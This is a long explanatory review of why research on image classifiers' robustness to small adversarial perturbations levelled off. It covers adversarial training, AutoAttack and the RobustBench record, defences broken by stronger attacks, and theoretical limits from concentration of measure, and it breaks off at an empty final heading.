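# Why research on image classifiers' robustness to small adversarial perturbations levelled off

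## The problem, how progress is measured, and the shape of the plateau

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, whose numerical weights come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in deep networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts two of their more troubling findings. On some datasets, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals, and a picture that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

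More than 3,000 papers on defences had followed by 2021, according to *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues behind the field's main public leaderboard. Accuracy under attack on that leaderboard rose quickly until 2020 and slowly afterwards, and researchers disagree about why.

The example throughout is WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. It is tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, horse and so on), with 10,000 images set aside for testing. After ordinary training, with no defence, the network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, according to RobustBench. If an attacker may shift every colour value in each image by up to 8 levels out of 255, its accuracy falls to 0.0%.

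Such small changes can have a large effect partly because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (1,024 pixels with three colours each). Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every number by the full allowance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the total by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Changing only one number moves it by about 0.03 times that size. Random noise of the same size as the attack mostly cancels out. With equal weights, it typically moves the total by less than twice the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same approach to work on them, and used it to build a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method.

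### Norms, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An Lp norm measures the size of δ, the list of 3,072 changes to an image. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. Croce and colleagues set the leaderboard's budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

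Under the 8/255 budget, an attacker can shift a pixel's red value from 120, on the scale from 0 to 255, to anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. The same limit applies to green and blue, so in whole levels the pixel can take 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 colours, most of them hard to tell apart. The attacker chooses colours for all 1,024 pixels at once. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the same red value could move only between 116 and 124.

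The L2 budget instead limits the perturbation's overall length, so an attacker can change some values more than others. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a length of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 levels in every value, or about 127 levels in a single one. An L-infinity attack that changes every value by the maximum allowed has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

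Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the perturbation budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower the figure. Certified methods give a mathematically guaranteed lower bound, but it is often far below the true robust accuracy.

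Croce and colleagues took the budgets from earlier work, assuming that no change within them alters what the image shows. They described robustness to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A network that has it may still fail against rotations, unusual colours or any other change outside the budget.

### Training against an attack

The strongest entries on the leaderboard nearly all descend from one method, adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, which for a training set of n images reads:

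$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

x_i is the i-th image, y_i is its correct label, and δ_i is the attacker's change to it. θ denotes the network's weights, and 𝒮 is the set of changes within the budget. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for weights that keep the average loss over images low even under those changes.

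For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

PGD starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient and keeps only the sign, which shows whether each colour value must go up or down to raise the loss. It moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. Then the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the edge. With α at two levels, a red value of 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps, and the projection keeps it there on the fifth.

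PGD could easily get stuck, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. This is decent evidence that an attacker who follows gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

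For each batch of images, the training procedure attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack found. It repeats the attack at every step because adversarial examples depend on the network's weights. After an update, an old example may be harmless and a new one may exist close to it, so a network trained on a fixed set of attacked images could learn to resist only those images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this procedure when the functions are smooth and the attack finds exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the case for the method rests partly on the observation that the loss under attack falls steadily during training.

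The inner attack also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack at this budget, the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Stronger attacks take more computation. Ten PGD steps are now customary, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with this many steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

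### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks used the same perturbation budget, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it.

PGD can fail without any outward sign. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant makes it more confident without changing its decisions, and can leave PGD with no gradient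 to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations, with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and the search resumes from the best image so far.
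- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss and steers the image towards nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, where the first two attacks look for the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that help.

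The loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t that of the target, and the bottom line uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiply every score by a thousand and the fraction stays the same, so inflated confidence no longer hides the slope.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly against all four attacks. The variety matters because a network can resist one attack and fail against another. One network that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second. Across 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13.

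RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts which networks may enter. A network must have usable gradients, because attacks without gradients are weaker. It must contain no randomness, which can change its answer from one run to the next and make the attacker's gradient estimates noisy. It also may not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because that makes computing gradients very slow or impossible. Croce and colleagues conceded that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred to test fewer defences reliably, having seen that the excluded defences mostly hinder attacks without adding much robustness.

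Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network, and the organisers rerun the test. The attacker has full knowledge of the network. Anyone may submit an adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defence, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest figure as "best known" robust accuracy. Such attacks have lowered the scores of a few entries. The one with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, is now listed at 73.10% and ranks second.

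*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with the best result from a large pool of other attacks across a range of budgets. On a scale where 100 means matching the pool's best, AutoAttack scored between 99.0 and 99.7 under L-infinity on eight held-out CIFAR-10 networks. Stronger attacks may still be found, but weaknesses in AutoAttack are unlikely to have distorted the record much. The paper's main objection is to measuring robustness at a single budget, as the record at 8/255 does. When it varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten networks in its sample moved at least two places in the ranking.

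### The record by year

The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, taken from the "best known" column in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. Each network's date is that of its paper.

| Year | Highest robust accuracy | Gain in points | Clean accuracy of that network | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 |
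| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| 2022 | no advance | 0 | – | – |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.51 | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16 (a modified WideResNet) |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | no advance | 0 | – | – |

The record rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020, or 11 a year, but by only about 8 from 2020 to 2024, or 2 a year. The total gain in 2021 was equivalent to 69 of the 10,000 test images.

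Percentage points may be an unfair measure of progress, since they become harder to gain as accuracy rises. The slowdown looks milder when measured by the share of images that attackers could still break. That share fell from 56% to 34% between 2018 and 2020, a relative drop of about 22% a year, and then to 26% by 2024, a drop of about 6% a year. Progress did slow, but "plateau" slightly overstates it, since accuracy under attack rose by more than seven points in 2023 and 2024.

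The flat stretch at the end is harder to interpret. In 2022 new networks joined the leaderboard but fell short of the record, with the best at 65.79%. The April 2026 copy, however, has ten entries from 2024 and none from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) used the same total of 98 defended networks, again with none later than 2024. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether nobody has beaten the record or people have stopped submitting.

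Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, has followed a similar path at a lower level. On its RobustBench leaderboard, the best entry from 2019 has 28.42% and the best from 2020 has 36.88%. Nothing from 2021 or 2022 beat that. The top entry, with 42.67% under AutoAttack, is from 2023, and the 2024 entries did not beat it once their scores were corrected using stronger attacks.

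### The competing explanations

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day", and say poor evaluation helped hold the field back. Bartoldson and colleagues blame the enormous amount of computation that current methods would need. They also blame a flaw in the benchmark, where some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. Others argue that robustness conflicts with clean accuracy, that a fully robust classifier is impossible in theory, or that researchers worked on too small a scale and made mostly incremental changes. Progress may also have levelled off simply because the problem was hard.

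## 2013–2020: most early defences fail and adversarial training survives

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 length, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. The search produced an adversarial example for every picture they tried. Changes that were hard to see made a network trained on ImageNet classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich".

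Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the network still classified 51% of the pictures correctly when noise had made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. A defence that copes with noise may therefore be useless against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

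Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training set, but finding each one took a slow search. The fast gradient sign method made this practical because it needs only one gradient calculation per picture. It is in effect a single PGD step as large as the whole perturbation budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack to train an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. However, they tested the network only with that same attack. The developers of many later defences likewise showed only that one particular attack failed, yet concluded that the network was robust.

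### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Defensive distillation was the most promising early defence. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it stopped the fast gradient sign method.

A network computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

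$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Defensive distillation starts by training a network at a high temperature, say 100, and recording its probabilities for each training picture (80% "seven" and 20% "one", for example). These probabilities become the labels for a second network of the same shape, also trained at 100. The second network then classifies new pictures at temperature 1. Researchers hoped that the softer labels would prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots in which adversarial examples lie.

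Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the network learns to make its scores about 100 times larger because training divides every score by 100. At temperature 1, the scores are no longer divided. Their average total size was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

If the correct class leads the runner-up by 5 points in the ordinary network, the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.7%. After distillation the lead is about 500 points, and the runner-up's probability is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes, so it rounds to zero too. An attacker who relies on that gradient then has no direction in which to change the image, even though the adversarial examples are as close as before. AutoAttack's second loss was later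 designed to get around this kind of gradient masking.

Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an undefended network, changing 45 pixels on average. The comparison slightly favours the undefended network because they had tuned the attack to distillation, but distillation still seems to have given little protection. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks that always succeeded against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising the distillation temperature did not affect how much they had to change an image.

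### Detectors fared no better

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and evaded them all. Six were much weaker than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Against attacks designed to evade them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

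Some detectors were second networks trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. To beat them, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", which the network outputs whenever the detector flags a picture. An ordinary attack on the combined network then finds pictures that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. One such detector caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack, made without knowledge of the detector, got past it 19% of the time, even when the detector was set so strictly that it rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. The attack on the combined network defeated the detector completely, with changes that people still could not see.

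Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always exactly zero until a typical attack changes them. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them the same method showed no difference between attacked and ordinary images.

The best of the ten detectors switched off random neurons, ran the network repeatedly, and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of its images. They then looked for changes that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack could easily have declared the defence sound. The detector did make attacks harder, since the changes needed on CIFAR-10 were about five times larger than without the detector. Their average L2 length was 1.1, which is invisible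 to people but more than twice the L2 budget that RobustBench later adopted.

### Seven of nine defences at one conference

By 2018 developers routinely tested their defences against multi-step attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

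| Defence | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy left after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
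| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags pictures at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards ones a generative model rates as likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | rebuilds the picture with a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on attacked images from an earlier network | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | 15% |
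| Adversarial training with PGD | trains on fresh attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

All the defences in the table except the last two masked gradients. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. Some of the broken defences had also been combined with adversarial training, but the table shows only their results without it.

Thermometer encoding masks gradients differently from distillation. With ten digits, the colour values 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the code unchanged and occasionally change a digit, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Its developers wanted to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training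 added.

Their own results gave reason to doubt their direct attack. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full knowledge of the defence, cut it only to 80%. Extra knowledge should not weaken an attack, so the direct attack was getting stuck. Athalye and colleagues fixed it by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training, which is worse than adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust because the network had trained against an attack that could not find the worst images.

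### Why adversarial training held up

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from their restart experiment that a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that uses only gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against opponents with limited computing power.

Results from other attacks supported the conjecture. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy against an attack with a different loss function, close to its 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, and at least 64% against adversarial examples generated on other networks.

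The strongest support for the conjecture came three years later, when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released network and measured 44.04% accuracy, three points below the 47.04% previously reported. Run separately, AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, which search in different ways, gave 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%. On one 2019 network with a high reported score, the same attacks gave 71.40%, 37.54% and 38.99%. Different attacks would be expected to agree closely if there were little left to find, so the conjecture looks nearly right for the released network, though it fails for networks that mask their gradients.

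Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness needs larger networks. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each training picture, rather than just the pictures themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. When they trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks labelled every picture as the same digit, although ordinary training could make them accurate. For CIFAR-10 they widened the network tenfold. They called the result "still far from satisfactory" but expected larger networks to improve it, and thought robust models might be within reach.

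### The re-evaluations of 2020

Warnings about weak testing led more researchers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended network.

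Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the outcome, and nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that did not track whether the network was wrong, so even a perfect search could fail to find a misclassified image. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had.

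A month later, Croce and Hein published a survey of 49 networks, which they tested with a fixed set of attacks, and reached a similar conclusion. Eight networks lost more than 30 percentage points of robust accuracy. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are still at the bottom of RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although all four classify about 90% or more of clean images correctly. Two of them appeared at major conferences, with reported robust accuracies of 32.32% and 15.5%.

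k-Winners-Take-All, just above them, masks gradients by design. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. The reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and repeating the gradient-free Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack exposed most of the overestimate but not all of it, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that no fixed set of attacks can replace one designed for the defence. Croce and Hein themselves proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test.

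### The record without the broken defences

Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the 8/255 budget, the highest reported robust accuracy was 68.7%, from a September 2019 paper. That network's actual robust accuracy was 36.45%, lower than that of the network Mądry and colleagues had trained two years earlier. Without these corrections, the field would appear to have made no progress for more than three years after 2019, because no network on the leaderboard had a confirmed score above 68.7% until 2023.

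The confirmed record therefore begins with adversarial training, at 44%, rather than with the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. As late as 2017, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had classified adversarial examples correctly. Both the rapid rise to 2020 and the slowdown that followed are real, since the leaderboard applies the same standard test to all those networks.

Poor evaluation surely wasted effort. Croce and Hein complained that without independent tests nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones. But poor evaluation is a weaker explanation for the plateau, because progress slowed after 2020, just when a reliable test became standard. If false results had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up once researchers could spot them easily. Some of the wasted years may have had delayed effects, but the timing suggests that something else held the field back.

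The re-evaluations also left the field with essentially one method. Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks all used variations or refinements of adversarial training, some with extra training data. Little has changed since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but says it is hard to scale to large models, does not protect against kinds of change it was not trained on, and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Because the field had no independent line of defences, these weaknesses limited its results as a whole.

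## 2018–2024: attempts to prove that no classifier can be robust

By 2020 adversarial training was the only defence that had held up, and it still left about a third of CIFAR-10 images open to attack. From 2018 several groups tried to prove that no classifier could do much better, mostly using a property of high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. If points are spread evenly enough, any region that holds a noticeable share of them lies close to nearly all the rest. If images are spread this way and a classifier gets a noticeable share of them wrong, a small change to almost any other image can produce an error.

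### How a 1% error rate can endanger every point

Suppose a "picture" is 3,072 random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of these pictures wrong. The errors are furthest from the other pictures when they all lie at one extreme, such as where the first number exceeds 2.33. Even then, the half of all pictures whose first number is above 0 lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error, and the 99% whose first number is above −2.33 lie within 4.65.

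These distances are tiny compared with the L2 length of a typical picture, which is about 55 (the square root of 3,072), or the distance between two random pictures, which is about 78. A picture's length is large because it combines thousands of directions. In any single direction, a picture is only about 1 unit from the centre, and the attacker needs to move in only one direction. For example, if the errors lay where the sum of all the numbers is highest, the attacker could spread the move of 2.33 over the whole picture and change each number by only 0.04.

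Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*. The data points lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors, even when it had to stay on the sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

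They proved that if errors cover a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error can be no more than about

$$d=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ of a normal distribution lies, such as 2.33 for 1%. The formula divides by √n because this sphere has radius 1. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10, and one in ten million limits it to about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

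Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all came close to the best distance possible under the formula. On this dataset, a network could become more robust only by making fewer errors. However, a simple network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary from the same 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. The theorem limits the robustness of classifiers that make errors, but it doesn't show that every classifier must make them.

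### From spheres to arbitrary pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, replaced the artificial dataset with almost any set of pictures. They treated a picture as a point in a cube, whose coordinates are its colour values, each between 0 and 1, and assumed that the classifier assigns some class to at most half of the cube. The other classes then cover at least half, and in high dimensions nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance of any region that large. The classifier therefore outputs that class, with no allowed change altering its answer, in only a small region.

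Under L2 changes of size ε, the safe region has a volume of at most e^(−2πε²)/(2πε). It can hold many of the class's pictures only if they crowd together there. Let U be the class's highest density, on a scale where pure random noise has density 1. A random picture from the class is then either already misclassified or open to attack with a probability of at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

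For pure noise, U is 1, and the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses gives a probability of at least 93%, regardless of the classifier's design, size or training. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for any space in which measure concentrates, provided that the classifier starts with some constant error rate.

However, the result depends heavily on U. At a budget of 0.5, the formula gives zero if the class is more than 15 times as dense as noise at any point. Real pictures are far denser than that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and almost no random noise looks like a cat. Even a class made of noise limited to the brighter half of each value's range would be 2³⁰⁷² times as dense as ordinary noise. The budget would then have to exceed 18 before the formula guaranteed a single adversarial example. *The Role of Input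 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem as a limit. As dimensions are added, the chance that a picture is misclassified or vulnerable approaches certainty if the density stays bounded, but nothing suggests that it does for photographs.

The theorem is weaker still for the L-infinity norm, which the main leaderboard uses. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even for pure noise. Shafahi and colleagues derived a sharper version, but with ten classes it also gives no useful bound once a class is about 12 times as dense as noise. They found that this weakness does not come from a loose proof. For example, a classifier that errs only when one particular colour value is in the top 1% of its range gets 1% of random pictures wrong. An attacker who may shift each value by 8 levels can push only another 3% or so into the error region, because changing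 the other 3,071 values does not help.

### Real images are unevenly spread

Gilmer and colleagues checked their argument on MNIST, whose handwritten digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary far more in some directions than in others. They built an error region at one end of the direction with the most variation. It held 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. This was much closer than its error rate required, so Gilmer and colleagues concluded that robustness on MNIST could be improved without reducing ordinary errors.

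Shafahi and colleagues showed that high dimension alone does not make images vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier only doubles, as does the L2 norm of the image itself. They then compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this partly to a lower fundamental limit on robustness for more varied images. That is plausible, but results from trained networks cannot establish it, because training may also work less well on varied images. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends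 on the data, the norm and the size of the perturbation allowed.

A more direct test is to measure how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared every CIFAR-10 training image with its nearest neighbour from another class. The smallest L-infinity distance was 0.212, or 54 levels out of 255. Between test images and training images of other classes, it was 0.220. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can make two images identical only if they differ by at most 16 levels everywhere, and every pair in these comparisons differed by at least 54 levels in at least one pixel value.

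Yang and colleagues proved that classes separated in this way allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest member. If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a change of size r moves a picture at most r from its own class and leaves it at least r from every other, so the nearest class stays the same (apart from exact ties). For CIFAR-10, the measured distances give an r of about 27 levels, more than three times the largest change the leaderboard allows.

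However, the proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible picture in each class, while the measurements cover only the pictures in the dataset. L-infinity distance is the largest of 3,072 differences, so two photographs of different cats are usually also far apart. A new photograph of a cat may therefore be no closer to the known cats than to the known dogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on all possible images, but the measurements do undermine the idea that CIFAR-10's classes lie so close together that an 8-level change must make a classifier confuse them.

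### How much concentration there is in CIFAR-10

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much concentration of measure must reduce robustness on real datasets. They searched for an error region that contains a given share of the images and takes in as few others as possible when expanded by the attacker's perturbation budget. Their method groups the most tightly packed images into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. The hypothetical classifier with this error region gets the unusual images wrong and keeps its errors away from the common ones.

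On CIFAR-10 test images, the best region found held 5.94% of the images and grew to 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. Concentration therefore cannot rule out a robust accuracy of roughly 82% for a classifier with about 6% ordinary errors, and that figure would rise if someone found a region that grows less. The same region grew to only 13.69% on the training images, so part of the 18% may come from fitting the boxes to too few images. Under the L2 norm at a budget of 0.49, the best region barely grew, from 5.14% to 5.83%.

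Mahloujifar and colleagues also looked for error regions that matched the ordinary error rate of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a region covering 14.22% of images grew to 29.21% once small perturbations were allowed, while attacks on the real network succeeded on 52.96% of images. On MNIST, the region grew to 8.28%, and attacks succeeded on 10.70%. Concentration may therefore account for most of the remaining errors on MNIST, but it leaves at least 23.75 percentage points unexplained on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues cautioned that they had found an error region, not a way to train a network with those errors, which might be much harder or even infeasible.

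Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist in so many dimensions only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in an exponentially small part of the space. This property, called concentration, is almost the opposite of the even spread that concentration of measure needs. The pictures must be packed this tightly because those that are safe from attack have to fit into what is left of a shape after a thin layer is trimmed from it, and in high dimensions the trim removes nearly all the volume. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions that loses 1% of its radius keeps less than a ten-trillionth of its volume.

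Crowding alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could crowd into the same place. Pal and colleagues showed that one exists if the crowded regions also stay mostly more than twice the perturbation budget apart. They gave an example on a sphere where one class gathers ever more densely around a single point and the other spreads over the rest. Shafahi and colleagues' bound places no limit on robustness in this example because U is infinite, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the classes robustly. Both theorems are correct, and which one applies to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed. Pal and colleagues took the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images are crowded in the way their theorem requires, though they did not measure this on CIFAR-10.

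### Limits computed from the images themselves

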